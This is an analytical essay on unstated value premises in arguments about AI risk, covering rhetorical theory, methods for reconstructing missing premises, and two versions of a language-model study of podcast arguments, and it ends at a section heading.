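# Implicit moral premises in arguments about AI risk: why speakers leave values unstated and how this affects debate

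## How an argument about AI risk can leave its values unstated

Researchers, executives and politicians argue about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm, and what governments and companies should do if it could. Much of what they say is factual or predictive, such as claims about what AI systems can do now, what they will do later and what effects particular causes would have. An implicit moral premise is a value judgement that such an argument depends on but the speaker did not state.

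A simple argument for alarm says that advanced AI may kill everyone, so we should stop building it. This moves from a forecast to an instruction, and a person could believe the forecast and refuse the instruction without contradicting herself, by rejecting a value judgment that the speaker left unstated. She might think that the chance is small enough to accept, that the diseases AI could cure justify the risk, or even, though few people do, that human extinction would be no great loss.

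Optimists play down a given AI risk, and pessimists stress it. The labels describe a person's view of a particular risk, so someone can be an optimist about extinction and a pessimist about jobs.

### The missing step

A premise is a statement that supports a conclusion, and logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, a term from Greek rhetoric. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle explained that a speaker can leave out a premise the audience already knows. To show that Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown, so listeners supply that premise themselves. Aristotle had in mind untrained listeners, who have trouble following a long chain of reasoning. He also warned that an argument fails to persuade if it starts from premises that people do not generally accept.

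According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, the core of Aristotle's enthymeme is arguing from opinions the audience already holds, not skipping a step. To make people believe *q*, the speaker finds some *p* that they accept and shows them that *q* follows from it. Later readers took an enthymeme to be a deduction with one premise left out, based on a passage that was really about choosing suitable premises. Braet, in *The Enthymeme in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, found no consensus among scholars about what marks an enthymeme, including whether it always has an implicit premise. Modern logic teaching mostly defines enthymemes as arguments with a part left out. Lander University's student guide *Enthymemes* describes the formal kind as a two-premise argument in which the speaker omits a premise or the conclusion.

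The modern definition is more useful for AI risk, but only Aristotle's version provides a test of when an omission is harmless. It is harmless when the audience actually holds the missing belief, which is easy to check for a fact about Olympic prizes but harder to check for a value.

Ancient speakers left out both kinds of premise. One of the encyclopedia's examples is the advice not to get an education, because one ought not to be envied. The speaker states the value, and the listener supplies the fact that people envy the educated. Another example is roughly that if the war caused our present troubles, we should make peace. The speaker gives a cause and a recommendation, and the listener has to agree that ending the troubles is worth whatever we must give up for peace. The one-line argument about AI has the same structure as the argument about the war.

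In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the statement that entitles a speaker to go from a ground to a claim. In his example, the ground is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that he is a British subject, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. A listener who doubts the warrant can ask for backing, which here means the nationality laws. In the AI argument, the forecast is the ground, "we should stop" is the claim, and the warrant would be something like "nobody should build a thing that may kill everyone". No statute backs that warrant, so a speaker would have to defend it as a moral position. The speaker would also have to deal with what Toulmin called rebuttals, the conditions under which the warrant fails, such as "unless going without it would be worse".

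In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that moral writers pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without remarking on it, a deduction he found "altogether inconceivable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that, on the dominant twentieth-century reading, Hume meant that no evaluative conclusion follows logically from purely factual premises. R. M. Hare and others call this rule Hume's Law.

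Some scholars think Hume was making a weaker claim. On one such reading, his point was that people first discover good and evil through feelings of approval and disapproval, and can then draw moral conclusions from facts about causes and effects. This reading fits the AI case fairly well. Someone with a settled horror of extinction will go from the forecast to "stop" without noticing a missing step. Writing that horror down as a premise lets other people see what they would be agreeing to.

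### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) sorts every premise in the arguments it studies into one of five types, which helps in identifying what an argument leaves out. The arguments are about AI and come from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, and the extended one, from September 2026, use the same five types. The examples in the table come from the 2026 version.

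| Type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | X is the case | Software can replace routine office jobs such as data entry (Kai-Fu Lee, investor and computer scientist) |
| Forecast | X will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually, through a series of slightly smarter systems (Yann LeCun, AI researcher) |
| Causal | X causes or prevents Y | Automation produces gaps in wealth and opportunity (Ray Dalio, investor) |
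| Definitional | X counts as Y | A claim that nobody can test is speculation and not science (Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist) |
| Evaluative | X is good or bad | Moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI) |

Forecasts and causal premises are easy to confuse. A forecast, such as "AI will kill everyone", gives no reason, while a causal premise explains how an outcome could come about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, gave a causal premise when he told Fridman that an AI on a poorly guarded computing cluster could improve itself unobserved until it was able to kill everyone.

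Evaluative premises include more than moral ones. Altman's example is moral in the ordinary sense, since it concerns what is good for people. But Truong and colleagues also class as evaluative Andreessen's statement that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which is a standard for how much evidence a person should demand before believing something. The 2025 version of the podcast study labels the whole class "moral/evaluative". The 2026 version drops "moral", and Truong and colleagues concede that their scheme does not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for belief. So a listener who dismisses the one-line argument may care about human survival as much as the speaker does, and only want better evidence before anyone acts on a "may".

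The 2026 version also distinguishes, within the class, evaluations of outcomes, such as "Extinction is bad," from evaluations of actions, such as "We should stop building AI." Most of what the one-line argument leaves out is what someone would need to get from the first claim to the second.

### The argument in full

Some of the missing pieces are not values at all. Somebody has to define "advanced AI", or nobody will know what to stop. Somebody also has to supply a causal premise, that stopping would in fact lower the chance of extinction and would not simply hand the work to less careful developers. With those in place, the argument may still need all of these:

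- Human extinction would be bad.
- It would be bad to some particular degree. The death of everyone alive is one measure of the loss, and the absence of every later generation is a much larger one.
- Some probability of extinction is too high to tolerate, and the actual probability is above it. (The second half of this is a forecast. The first half is not.)
- People may give up the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines and greater wealth, for the sake of avoiding the risk.
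- Certain interests count: those of people alive now, perhaps those of people not yet born, perhaps those of animals or of AI systems themselves.
- Somebody has the right to make the decision. The "we" in "we should stop" could be a company, a government, an electorate or the whole world.

A warrant like "nobody should build a thing that may kill everyone" combines several moral premises, and a listener who agrees with it has probably considered only how bad extinction would be.

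The judgement that human extinction is unacceptable settles very little. In the September 2026 version, Truong and colleagues judge that both LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy hold it, yet the two disagree sharply about extinction risk. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. None of the 23 premises listed for the pair is evaluative. The two men draw analogies to turbojets and perpetual motion machines, but in these arguments neither man states what probability of extinction he would accept or who he thinks should decide.

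Suppose Anna and Ben agree that extinction would be terrible and that there is a 2 percent chance of it if AI development goes ahead. Anna counts everyone who might ever live, so she thinks the loss would be vastly greater than anything AI could give people alive today. She thinks one in a million is the most that anyone may risk, she would wait decades longer for new medicines, and she wants an international treaty to settle the question. Ben counts only the people alive now, many of whom will die of diseases that AI might cure. He would accept a risk of a few percent, he thinks it wrong to make the sick suffer for other people's caution, and he would leave the decision to national governments. Anna therefore wants development to stop and Ben wants it to continue, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

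Two people can agree on the chance of extinction and still disagree about whether to build, because they value the outcomes differently. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, *L* the loss if it happens and *B* the benefit if all goes well, and set the value of stopping at zero. Building then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only when *L*/*B* is smaller than (1 − *p*)/*p*. With *p* at 2 percent, that limit is 49. If Ben thinks extinction would be 20 times as bad as success would be good, he should build. If Anna thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad, she should not, and she would have to lower her forecast to about one in a thousand before building had a positive expected value. The calculation also assumes that one may trade a chance of killing everyone for benefits. Anna rejects that trade when the chance is above one in a million, whatever the benefits.

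In real disputes, the speakers usually differ on facts as well. The 2026 version of the podcast study compares Altman and Dalio on employment. Both expected automation to take many jobs, but Altman thought the transition no cause for concern, while Dalio wanted it treated as an emergency. They disagreed about causes, in particular whether the gains would spread and whether the job market would recover on its own. But Dalio's conclusion also rests on two evaluative premises that he did not state and that the researchers' method supplied: that polarisation and inequality are serious harms, and that a change that harms many people calls for emergency planning even if it is good on average. Truong and colleagues trace the dispute to two causal and two evaluative conflicts, and call the pair rare for that reason.

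The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned on the same podcast that machines built to capture human intimacy could destroy the foundations of society. He left unstated, among other values, that this would be catastrophically bad. Aristotle would have accepted that omission, since any audience will supply the premise. But many people reject Dalio's premise about changes that are good on average, and a listener who supplied the opposite view would think Dalio had described a success.

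### What published versions of the case include

Speech is loose, and one might expect written arguments to do better. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Grace and Young published in August 2024, is a good place to check, because it breaks the best-known arguments into numbered steps and sets counterarguments beside them. (An existential risk is, roughly, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.)

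The opening entry, for example, is an argument that AIs will control the future and steer it in ways at odds with human welfare or human values. Its premises are that humans will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, that humans will not work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain the power they need. These premises are all forecasts. The counterarguments are also empirical, such as that AI may not tend to have harmful goals, or that the more competent side may not always win. Other entries are based on humanity's dominance over other species, the speed of change, AI's help in developing dangerous technologies, or developers' lack of understanding of how the systems they train work internally.

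Value words appear only in passing, for example in claims that the future may be "bad by human lights" or that competition may lead to outcomes undesirable to all parties. None of the ten arguments specifies a tolerable level of risk, weighs the danger against what AI might do for people, or identifies who may decide. The argument that comes closest to addressing whose values count is about human beings. According to this argument, people who agree on what is good today might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. This is a prediction about how people will differ and includes no judgement about whose view should prevail.

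AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the reference version on the group's wiki, presents its arguments as reasons to think that AI may cause extinction or drastically limit human influence over the long-run future. One can support that claim about what may happen without saying what anybody should do, so leaving values unstated is not a fault in the list. It becomes a gap in the argument when a reader goes from the list to a policy.

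The missing values are nearly visible in two arguments. One holds that AI will have very large impacts and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. AI Impacts replies that small acts can also have large effects, so by this reasoning perhaps nobody should ever leave the house. The joke works only because readers already accept that some risks are worth taking, which is a view about tolerable probability. The other argument, from expert opinion, is that the median members of several expert groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4 and 5 percent. Readers are left to decide whether 0.4 percent is alarming or reassuring. In Anna and Ben's calculation, the limit on *L*/*B* falls from 249 to 19 as the probability rises across that range. Ben, whose ratio is 20, would build at nearly every probability in the range, while Anna, whose ratio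 is 1,000, would build at none.

An AI researcher who replied to the list in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* called the risk "absolutely real" but still recommended continuing work on both capabilities and safety, because they thought the danger was far enough away. This researcher and someone who wants to stop disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous, and partly about how long it is acceptable to keep building something that people expect to become dangerous.

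## How unstated values are found in transcripts

An analyst who reports that a speaker left out a value has to identify that value, and the speaker's words alone are rarely enough to do so. Someone who says "AI may kill everyone, so we should stop building it" could be relying on a limit to acceptable risk, a duty to future generations or a distrust of the companies involved. Philosophers have developed ways of choosing among these possibilities by hand. Truong and colleagues had language models do something similar with several hundred podcast interviews, and their two attempts produced very different figures for how often speakers leave values out.

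### Reconstructing an argument by hand

The usual method has about five steps.

1. Write down the conclusion, staying close to the speaker's words.
2. List the reasons the speaker gave for it.
3. Work out what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow.
4. Where several premises would do, weigh the weakest of them against the one that the speaker's other remarks support.
5. Suppose the speaker rejected the chosen premise, and ask whether she would still hold the conclusion. If she would, she was probably relying on something else.

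The third step has a trivial solution. If a speaker offers *p* as a reason for *q*, adding the premise "if *p*, then *q*" always makes the argument valid. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), in which trained annotators looked for missing premises in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration, treats this as a standard objection to reconstructing arguments by logic alone. The conditional is also the weakest premise that works, because any premise that takes us from *p* to *q* must imply it. An analyst who always chose the weakest sufficient premise would write "if AI may kill everyone, then we should stop building it" and learn nothing new.

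Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, two Dutch argumentation theorists, called this bare conditional the "logical minimum". They advised analysts to look further for the "pragmatic optimum", the most informative premise that the context lets them attribute to the speaker. For the one-line argument, that premise might be "Nobody should build a thing that may kill everyone". It also covers engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, so an analyst can compare it with what the speaker says about those.

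More informative premises are also easier to get wrong. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an argument that relies on the premise that a particular medicine reduces cold symptoms, and a reconstruction that claims all medicines reduce them. Anyone would reject the second premise, and might then reject the argument even though it never depended on that premise. This is the straw man fallacy. Pastor and Oostdijk repeat a warning from the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors that anyone who supplies missing premises can be accused of it.

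Walton contributed a catalogue of argumentation schemes, which are stereotyped patterns of everyday reasoning. In the argument from goal, for example, the speaker holds that some goal is desirable and that some action achieves it, and concludes that we should support the action. Analysts can use a scheme to work out what kind of premise to look for. In an example that Pastor and Oostdijk use, someone refuses the COVID vaccine because she hopes to have children one day. The only premise that fits comfortably is that the vaccine causes infertility. The one-line argument about AI fits the argument from goal, so the analyst should look for a value (avoiding extinction is desirable) and a causal premise (stopping would achieve it). But the scheme has no slot for what would be lost by stopping, so an analyst could fill it in completely and still miss the value that divides the speaker from her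 opponents.

In *Identifying Implicit Assumptions* (1982), the American philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished the assumptions an argument needs from the assumptions a person uses. An analyst can find needed assumptions by studying the argument. Used assumptions are facts about a person's mind, so the evidence for them is what she says elsewhere or how she answers when asked. The two can differ. "We should stop building AI" needs some view about who has the right to decide, but many people who say it have never thought about that. Someone else may say it mainly because she thinks machines should not do creative work, an assumption her stated argument does not need.

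The fifth step is meant to find used assumptions, and it requires guessing what the speaker would say. In a live conversation, the other person can ask. An analyst working from a transcript has to rely on the rest of what the speaker said, so the fourth step is the most important one for recorded debates.

### Dalio and Altman on jobs

Ray Dalio's argument about automation shows how much can depend on the choice. He concluded that society should treat the coming job losses as an emergency. He reasoned that automation will displace many workers and produce gaps in wealth and opportunity. Neither reason establishes how bad such gaps are or what would count as an emergency. The September 2026 version of the podcast study supplies two unstated values: polarisation and inequality are serious harms, and a change that harms many people calls for emergency planning even if it is good on average.

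At least four premises could stand in the second position:

- If automation produces these gaps, it calls for emergency planning.
- Harm to many people calls for emergency planning, even when the average person gains.
- No change is acceptable if it leaves anybody worse off.
- Gaps of this size lead to conflict that ends up hurting nearly everybody, including the people who gained at first.

The first premise is the logical minimum. The third would also support Dalio's conclusion, but it would rule out almost every economic change in history, so nobody should attribute it to an investor without strong evidence. The study's models chose the second, which is a reasonable choice but a contestable value. Suppose automation costs 10 million workers $20,000 a year each and brings 300 million other people $2,000 a year each. The losses come to $200 billion a year and the gains to $600 billion. Someone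 who judges changes by their total effect would call this a success, though they might favour some compensation, while someone who accepts the second premise would call it an emergency.

The fourth premise is causal, and it changes what the dispute is about. Someone who believed it could fully accept the total-effect view and still want emergency planning, because he would expect the total to turn negative. He could give up the second premise and keep the conclusion, so for him, at least, that premise fails the test in the fifth step. The study's other recovered value, that polarisation is a serious harm, fits this reading of Dalio at least as well. The words "even if it is good on average" come from the reconstruction, and they produce much of the conflict with Sam Altman.

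Altman's argument also relies on an unstated value. He said that moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable, and concluded that the transition was no cause for concern. That conclusion depends on some view about people who lose out, such as a 55-year-old driver who never finds another job as good. He could think that there will be few of them, which is a forecast, or that everyone else's gains justify their losses, which is a value judgment. Many listeners would dispute that judgment as readily as others would dispute Dalio's premise.

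If Dalio's real reason was that inequality leads to conflict, at least one of the two disagreements that Truong and colleagues counted as evaluative may instead be causal, and evidence about past waves of automation could help settle it. The recorded arguments are consistent with both readings.

### How the podcast study automates the work

Finding unstated values by hand for every guest on a long-running podcast would take years. Pastor and Oostdijk estimated that trained annotators can annotate about 7.5 tweets an hour, and most of their annotators found more than two hours of annotation a day excruciating. The December 2025 version of the podcast study covers 463 transcripts of conversations that typically last two or three hours.

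GPT-4.1 first divided each transcript into single-theme segments of roughly 10 to 20 minutes. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarised what the guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. GPT-4.1 then compared the two summaries with the full transcript and wrote a final summary, which could combine parts of both.

The next stage used the summaries rather than the transcripts. Two "workers", DeepSeek and Claude, each turned the summary into reasoning chains without seeing the other's answers. A chain is a conclusion together with its premises and the links between them. For every premise, the worker recorded which of the five types it belonged to, whether the speaker had stated it or left it implicit, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A second prompt told each worker to check its own output for errors, including missing premises and conclusions without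 enough support. GPT-4.1, the "integrator", then compared the two sets of chains for faithfulness and logic, and either picked one or combined them. Truong and colleagues report a reliability score of 0.78 for this stage, based on how often all three models agreed.

The September 2026 version keeps the same basic design, with DeepSeek and Claude models as workers under an integrator. It still extracts arguments from summaries and leaves out the words of the host, Lex Fridman.

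Truong and colleagues justify letting the models add premises by assuming that each guest was trying to give a coherent argument, though not necessarily a sincere or correct one. Any premise logically needed to connect the guest's stated reasons to his conclusion then counts as part of his argument. They suggest checking the assumption afterwards by looking for contradictions within a chain. This can reveal that a guest said two incompatible things, but it will rarely reveal a gap in his reasoning, because the models are instructed to fill gaps and a suitable premise can fill any gap.

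This method looks for what Ennis calls needed assumptions, those an argument requires. The December 2025 version treats them as used assumptions, those the speaker actually relied on, when it infers that speakers regard their unstated moral premises as uncontroversial. A guest who never thought of a premise cannot regard it as uncontroversial.

### Two versions, two sets of rates

The two versions of the study report these figures.

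| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions analysed | 1,130 | 1,943 |
| Arguments with at least one implicit premise | 95.84% | 76.0% |
| Evaluative premises left implicit | over 90% | 42.5% |
| Definitional premises left implicit | about half | 39.7% |
| Causal premises left implicit | about half | 32.3% |
| Factual premises left implicit | very few | about 9% |
| Forecasts left implicit | a minority | about 5% |

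Evaluative premises are the most likely to be implicit in both versions. But speakers almost never stated their values in the first version, while in the second they stated more than half of the values recorded. The 90 percent figure is therefore not an established fact about how people talk about AI, since the same researchers cut it by more than half within a year.

The corpus changed between the two versions, since the later one includes newer interviews, such as those with Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the results also changed for interviews that are in both. The clearest case is the one with Roman Yampolskiy. The December 2025 version gives him a chain of 31 premises, seven of them implicit. Five of the seven are moral:

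- Humanity being destroyed is bad.
- Humans experiencing extreme, possibly unending suffering is bad.
- Humans losing meaning and purpose is bad.
- Humanity becoming powerless is bad.
- Unavoidable catastrophic risks to humanity are morally unacceptable.

The models gave all five the maximum confidence score of 100, though these were the least informative premises. In the same version, the implicit premises in Yann LeCun's argument scored between 75 and 85. One of those is that gradual development leaves time to develop safety measures, which pessimists dispute.

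The argument depends little on any of the five moral premises. The conclusion in that version is that superintelligent AI poses overwhelming and probably catastrophic risks that nobody can adequately control. Someone who thought that losing one's purpose was no great harm could still accept that conclusion. The fifth premise goes further than the conclusion, which leaves open whether anyone should accept the risks. The study's notation probably encouraged these additions. It has a special link that joins an outcome to a judgement of that outcome, so a chain that lists four bad outcomes tends to acquire four statements that they are bad.

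In the September 2026 version, the chain from Yampolskiy contains no evaluative premises. Its conclusion has also changed, and is now that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. That is a claim about what is possible, so it needs no value to support it. The first step of the procedure, writing down the conclusion, therefore determined whether there would be a value to find. If the models had written the conclusion as "we should not build superintelligence", the argument would have needed several evaluative premises.

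Trivial additions have an even larger effect on the share of arguments with at least one implicit premise. If each premise has a 22 percent chance of being implicit, independently of the others, an argument with six premises has a 1 − 0.78⁶ chance of containing at least one, or about 77 percent. Adding an implicit "that would be bad" to every argument raises the figure to 100 percent without revealing anything new about the speakers. This share mostly reflects how long the arguments are and how readily the models add premises.

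In the comparisons between optimists and pessimists about extinction, evaluative premises made up about 15 percent of all premises in the first version and about 17 percent in the second. Applying each version's overall rate gives a rough breakdown of these values. In the first version, 100 premises would include about 14 unstated values, which the models added, and at most one or two that the speakers had stated. In the second, they would include about seven unstated values and nine or ten stated ones.

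Dropping premises like "humanity being destroyed is bad" could explain the first change but not the second. The second is probably due in part to the wider category. When Truong and colleagues stopped calling the class "moral", standards of evidence, such as Marc Andreessen's rule about extraordinary claims, fitted into it more naturally, and people tend to state such standards openly. Model quality may also have contributed. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* compares 13 leading models on reconstructing arguments and finds that the more expensive ones generally do it better. Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed without running the old prompts on the new corpus or the new prompts on the old one.

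The December 2025 version also concludes that an implicit premise is most likely to be a moral one, but its own figures do not support this. They show instead that a moral premise is very likely to be implicit. In the extinction debate, causal premises were nearly twice as common as moral ones, and about half of them were implicit, so the two types contributed about equally to the unstated part of the argument. At the September 2026 rates, 100 premises about extinction would include roughly nine implicit premises about how the world works (causal) and seven about what is good or bad (evaluative).

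Some findings about who leaves premises unstated look fragile for the same reason. In the first version, the share of implicit premises was 4.5 percentage points lower in pessimistic arguments than in neutral ones, which suggested that pessimists spell out their reasoning more. The second version finds no reliable difference. The first version also reports that technology executives rely on moral premises more than academics do, and that implicit premises account for the entire difference. The models wrote those implicit premises, so the finding may reflect how models complete an executive's argument as much as how executives think.

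Both versions have a deeper difficulty because there is no natural limit to the number of premises a person leaves out. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model for one, two or three intermediate steps between a premise and a claim. The model supplies as many as the prompt requests, and none of the three is the true number. A rate like 42.5 percent is the share of listed premises that the speaker did not state, and the length of the list depends on the analyst's instructions. The values that separated Anna and Ben in the earlier example, such as the highest tolerable chance of extinction, would not raise the rate if the speakers' conclusions did not recommend an action.

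Annotators can limit how many unstated premises and conclusions they add by excluding those nobody would dispute. Pastor and Oostdijk accept a missing premise or conclusion only if it expresses a stance on the topic, and they tell annotators to ignore neutral material even when the argument needs it. They counted 502 of their 1,482 tweets as arguments with something missing. That third is not comparable with the 76 percent from the podcast, because many of the other tweets contained no argument. But the rule would be easy to apply to AI debates. It would probably exclude "humanity being destroyed is bad" among most groups of people, and it would keep Dalio's premise about harm to many.

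### How well the reconstructions hold up

For the September 2026 version, two reviewers independently read 200 reasoning chains. Neither found invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. In an earlier round, the reviewers had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. Both rounds used the same 30 summaries, so the better result does not come from fresh material.

An acceptance rate of 98 percent is good evidence that the models represented the summaries sensibly, but weaker evidence that they found the right missing premises, because agreeing with a finished reconstruction is much easier than producing the same one independently. For example, in Pastor and Oostdijk's project, the validators, who read other people's reconstructions before deciding, agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other. The two researchers decline to treat this as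 proof that the majority was right. A reviewer who read the chain from Dalio would probably accept the premise about harm to many, but might have accepted the premise about conflict just as readily.

People who work from scratch agree only moderately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the tweet annotators reached 0.516 on whether a tweet had a missing premise or conclusion of the right kind. While the guidelines were still being developed, three student volunteers began at 0.018 and rose to 0.454 by the third set of tweets, after they had to write out each premise and conclusion and the researchers narrowed the range of topics that counted. In one of the older datasets that Pastor and Oostdijk review, people wrote premises to connect 500 pairs of claims, and the wording of different writers overlapped by only 32 percent. That is far below 98 percent,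 but it understates how much they agreed, since two people can put the same idea in different words.

The review also covered only the step from summary to chain, so it would not have caught errors in the summaries, and summarising is the step where values are most likely to be lost. A guest who says "and that would be horrible, obviously" in the middle of a technical explanation has stated an evaluative premise. A summary that cuts digressions and filler might well drop the remark, and the models would later add it back as an unstated premise.

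Leaving out the host creates a similar problem. Suppose Fridman asks whether it would be a tragedy for truck drivers to lose their livelihoods, and the guest replies, "Of course, and it will happen within ten years." The guest has agreed with a value that was stated mostly in the question. A summary of the guest's views may keep only the forecast, and the value would then count as implicit. Such exchanges are common in interviews, so some of the unstated values in the data were probably stated during the interview.

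The summaries can also remove the evidence an analyst needs to choose between candidate premises. In the December 2025 version, GPT-4.1 was instructed to keep a speaker's philosophical or ethical beliefs only if the speaker had used them to support a view about AI. If Dalio had spent half an hour on how inequality leads to civil conflict and only later turned to automation, the models that reconstructed his argument might not have received the discussion of inequality, which a human analyst would have looked at first.

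In a long pipeline, a mistake at one stage can also become the input to the next. *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* compares ways of getting models to write counter-arguments that attack an opponent's premises, including unstated ones, on 100 debate topics. Single-step prompts consistently beat multi-step pipelines, partly because invented content had less opportunity to spread. Writing a counter-argument is a different task from reconstructing an argument, and the reviewers of the podcast study found no invented content in the chains they read. Still, a useful check would be to give a current model a complete transcript, including the host's questions, and see whether it marks the same values as unstated. The podcast study split episodes into summaries partly because its worker models could not take in a whole episode in one prompt.

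A convincing test would have people reconstruct a sample of arguments from the recordings before seeing the models' versions. Asking the guests themselves would be even better. Dalio, for example, could say whether he would still want emergency planning if he were sure that inequality would not lead to conflict.

### Other ways of detecting premises and values

Researchers who study missing premises with computers often use multiple choice to avoid the problem of open-ended answers. Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, used a set of arguments from online debates. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible premises, only one of which properly connects the reason to the claim. A single model, GPT-4o-mini, chose correctly in 79.3 percent of 444 test items, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

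The researchers then had two copies of the model discuss each item for up to ten rounds. When each copy chose the premise it found more convincing and the two took turns responding, accuracy rose to 86.9 percent. The discussion corrected 49 of the 92 mistakes the single model had made and introduced 15 new ones. When the researchers instead assigned each copy a premise to defend, accuracy fell to about 70 percent, well below that of the single model. The copies tended to keep defending their assigned premises even when those were weaker.

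This is encouraging for designs that use several models, though the podcast study's workers don't receive each other's answers, so they cannot correct each other in the same way. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, cheap model, and today's best systems would probably score higher. The larger difference is that picking the better of two premises tests whether a model can recognise a good one that a person has already written, while an analyst of Dalio's argument has to think of the premise about conflict herself.

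Even with two options, the right answer can be debatable. In one item from Ku and colleagues, the claim is that young people's votes matter, and the reason is that all votes matter. The two options are that many young people vote and that many do not. The claim follows from the reason without either option. To choose, a reader has to guess whether the speaker wanted to credit young people for voting or urge more of them to vote, which is a question more about the speaker's purpose and values than about logic.

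Other researchers try to name the value behind an argument directly, without first reconstructing the missing sentence. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (2022), Johannes Kiesel and colleagues listed 54 values, such as having freedom of thought, based on research in psychology. They had people label 5,270 arguments with the values they appeal to. The first automatic classifiers did poorly on most of the values, with an average F1 score of 0.25 out of a maximum of 1. F1 penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

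A public competition called ValueEval followed in 2023, with 39 teams, more than 9,000 arguments and 20 broader categories of value. The highest score in any category was 0.87, for concern for nature, which arguments tend to mention by name. No team scored above 0.39 in categories such as humility and hedonism. These systems are several years older than current models, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now.

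In arguments about AI risk, classifying values more accurately into the same categories would still leave much of the problem. A label such as "security" or "caring for others" identifies what someone values, but not how much of it they would give up for something else. Anna and Ben both care about human survival and about sick people, so a perfect classifier might give their arguments identical labels. But they disagree about how to count people who do not exist yet and what chance of disaster is acceptable, and the categories cover neither question.

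## Why speakers leave their values out

Suppose Anna thinks it is wrong for anyone to take a risk of extinction greater than one in a million. On a podcast, she says that AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone and that development should stop, but she never mentions her limit. She might assume that every listener shares it, or she might never have put it into words. She might believe that a scientist should stick to probabilities, or the host might only have asked how likely extinction is. The transcript would be the same in all four cases.

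Truong and colleagues favour the first explanation. In the December 2025 version of the podcast study, they infer that speakers consider their moral premises uncontroversial. They base this on how rarely speakers state those premises, since nobody asked the guests. The researchers also don't claim to know why people argue as they do. In the same version, they say their reasoning chains describe expressed opinions, not a speaker's complete mental model. In the September 2026 version, they ask where opposing arguments diverge, but not why people hold the beliefs behind them.

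Some speakers may deliberately leave their values unstated to hold together a coalition whose members disagree about them. Others may leave them out for several reasons unrelated to strategy.

### Saving words

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Listeners who trust a speaker to follow this maxim can work out what she left unsaid. *Employing and Exploiting the Presumptions of Communication in Argumentation* (Jacobs, 2016) applies the same theory to arguments.

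The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a more exact account of when a remark is unnecessary. On his account, the common ground of a conversation consists of the propositions that everyone accepts for its purposes and recognises that everyone else accepts. These propositions leave open many ways the world could be, and an assertion is meant to rule some of them out. If "human extinction would be bad" is already in the common ground, a speaker who asserts it rules out no further possibilities.

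When someone states the obvious, listeners tend to look for some other point in the remark. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, found that people who read an obvious statement can draw extra conclusions that make it informative. In an example from their earlier work, readers learn that Lisa went swimming and brought her swimsuit, and some may conclude that she usually forgets it. Similarly, if someone said that the death of everyone would be bad, listeners might wonder who had denied it.

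Jackson and Jacobs (1980), in *Structure of conversational argument*, explain missing premises by the way people take turns. Many turns come in pairs, such as a request and its acceptance. People start to argue when the second turn doesn't come, or when they expect it won't, and they give only as much reasoning as they need to repair the disagreement. On this account, Anna would mention her limit as soon as the host said that 2 percent sounded fairly low, but would have no reason to mention it earlier.

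If speakers are trying to save words, they should leave out the values they expect listeners to share and state the ones they expect listeners to dispute. Marc Andreessen fits this pattern, since he stated his demand for extraordinary proof while dismissing people who think the existing arguments are good enough. The employment debate fits poorly. Sam Altman stated his value about better jobs, which hardly anyone disputes, while Ray Dalio, according to the study's reconstruction, left out his value about emergency planning, even though many people reject it. Speakers are also less concise than this theory implies. Kravtchenko and Demberg note that redundant remarks are quite common in natural dialogue, and a guest who has three hours to talk has little need to save words.

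Economy has the advantage of explaining omissions of every kind. In the September 2026 figures, speakers left out definitional premises nearly as often as evaluative ones, and causal premises about three-quarters as often. Moral reticence isn't needed to explain why people skip definitions, so an explanation that applies only to values may have just a modest difference in rates left to account for.

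### Goals that seem good in themselves

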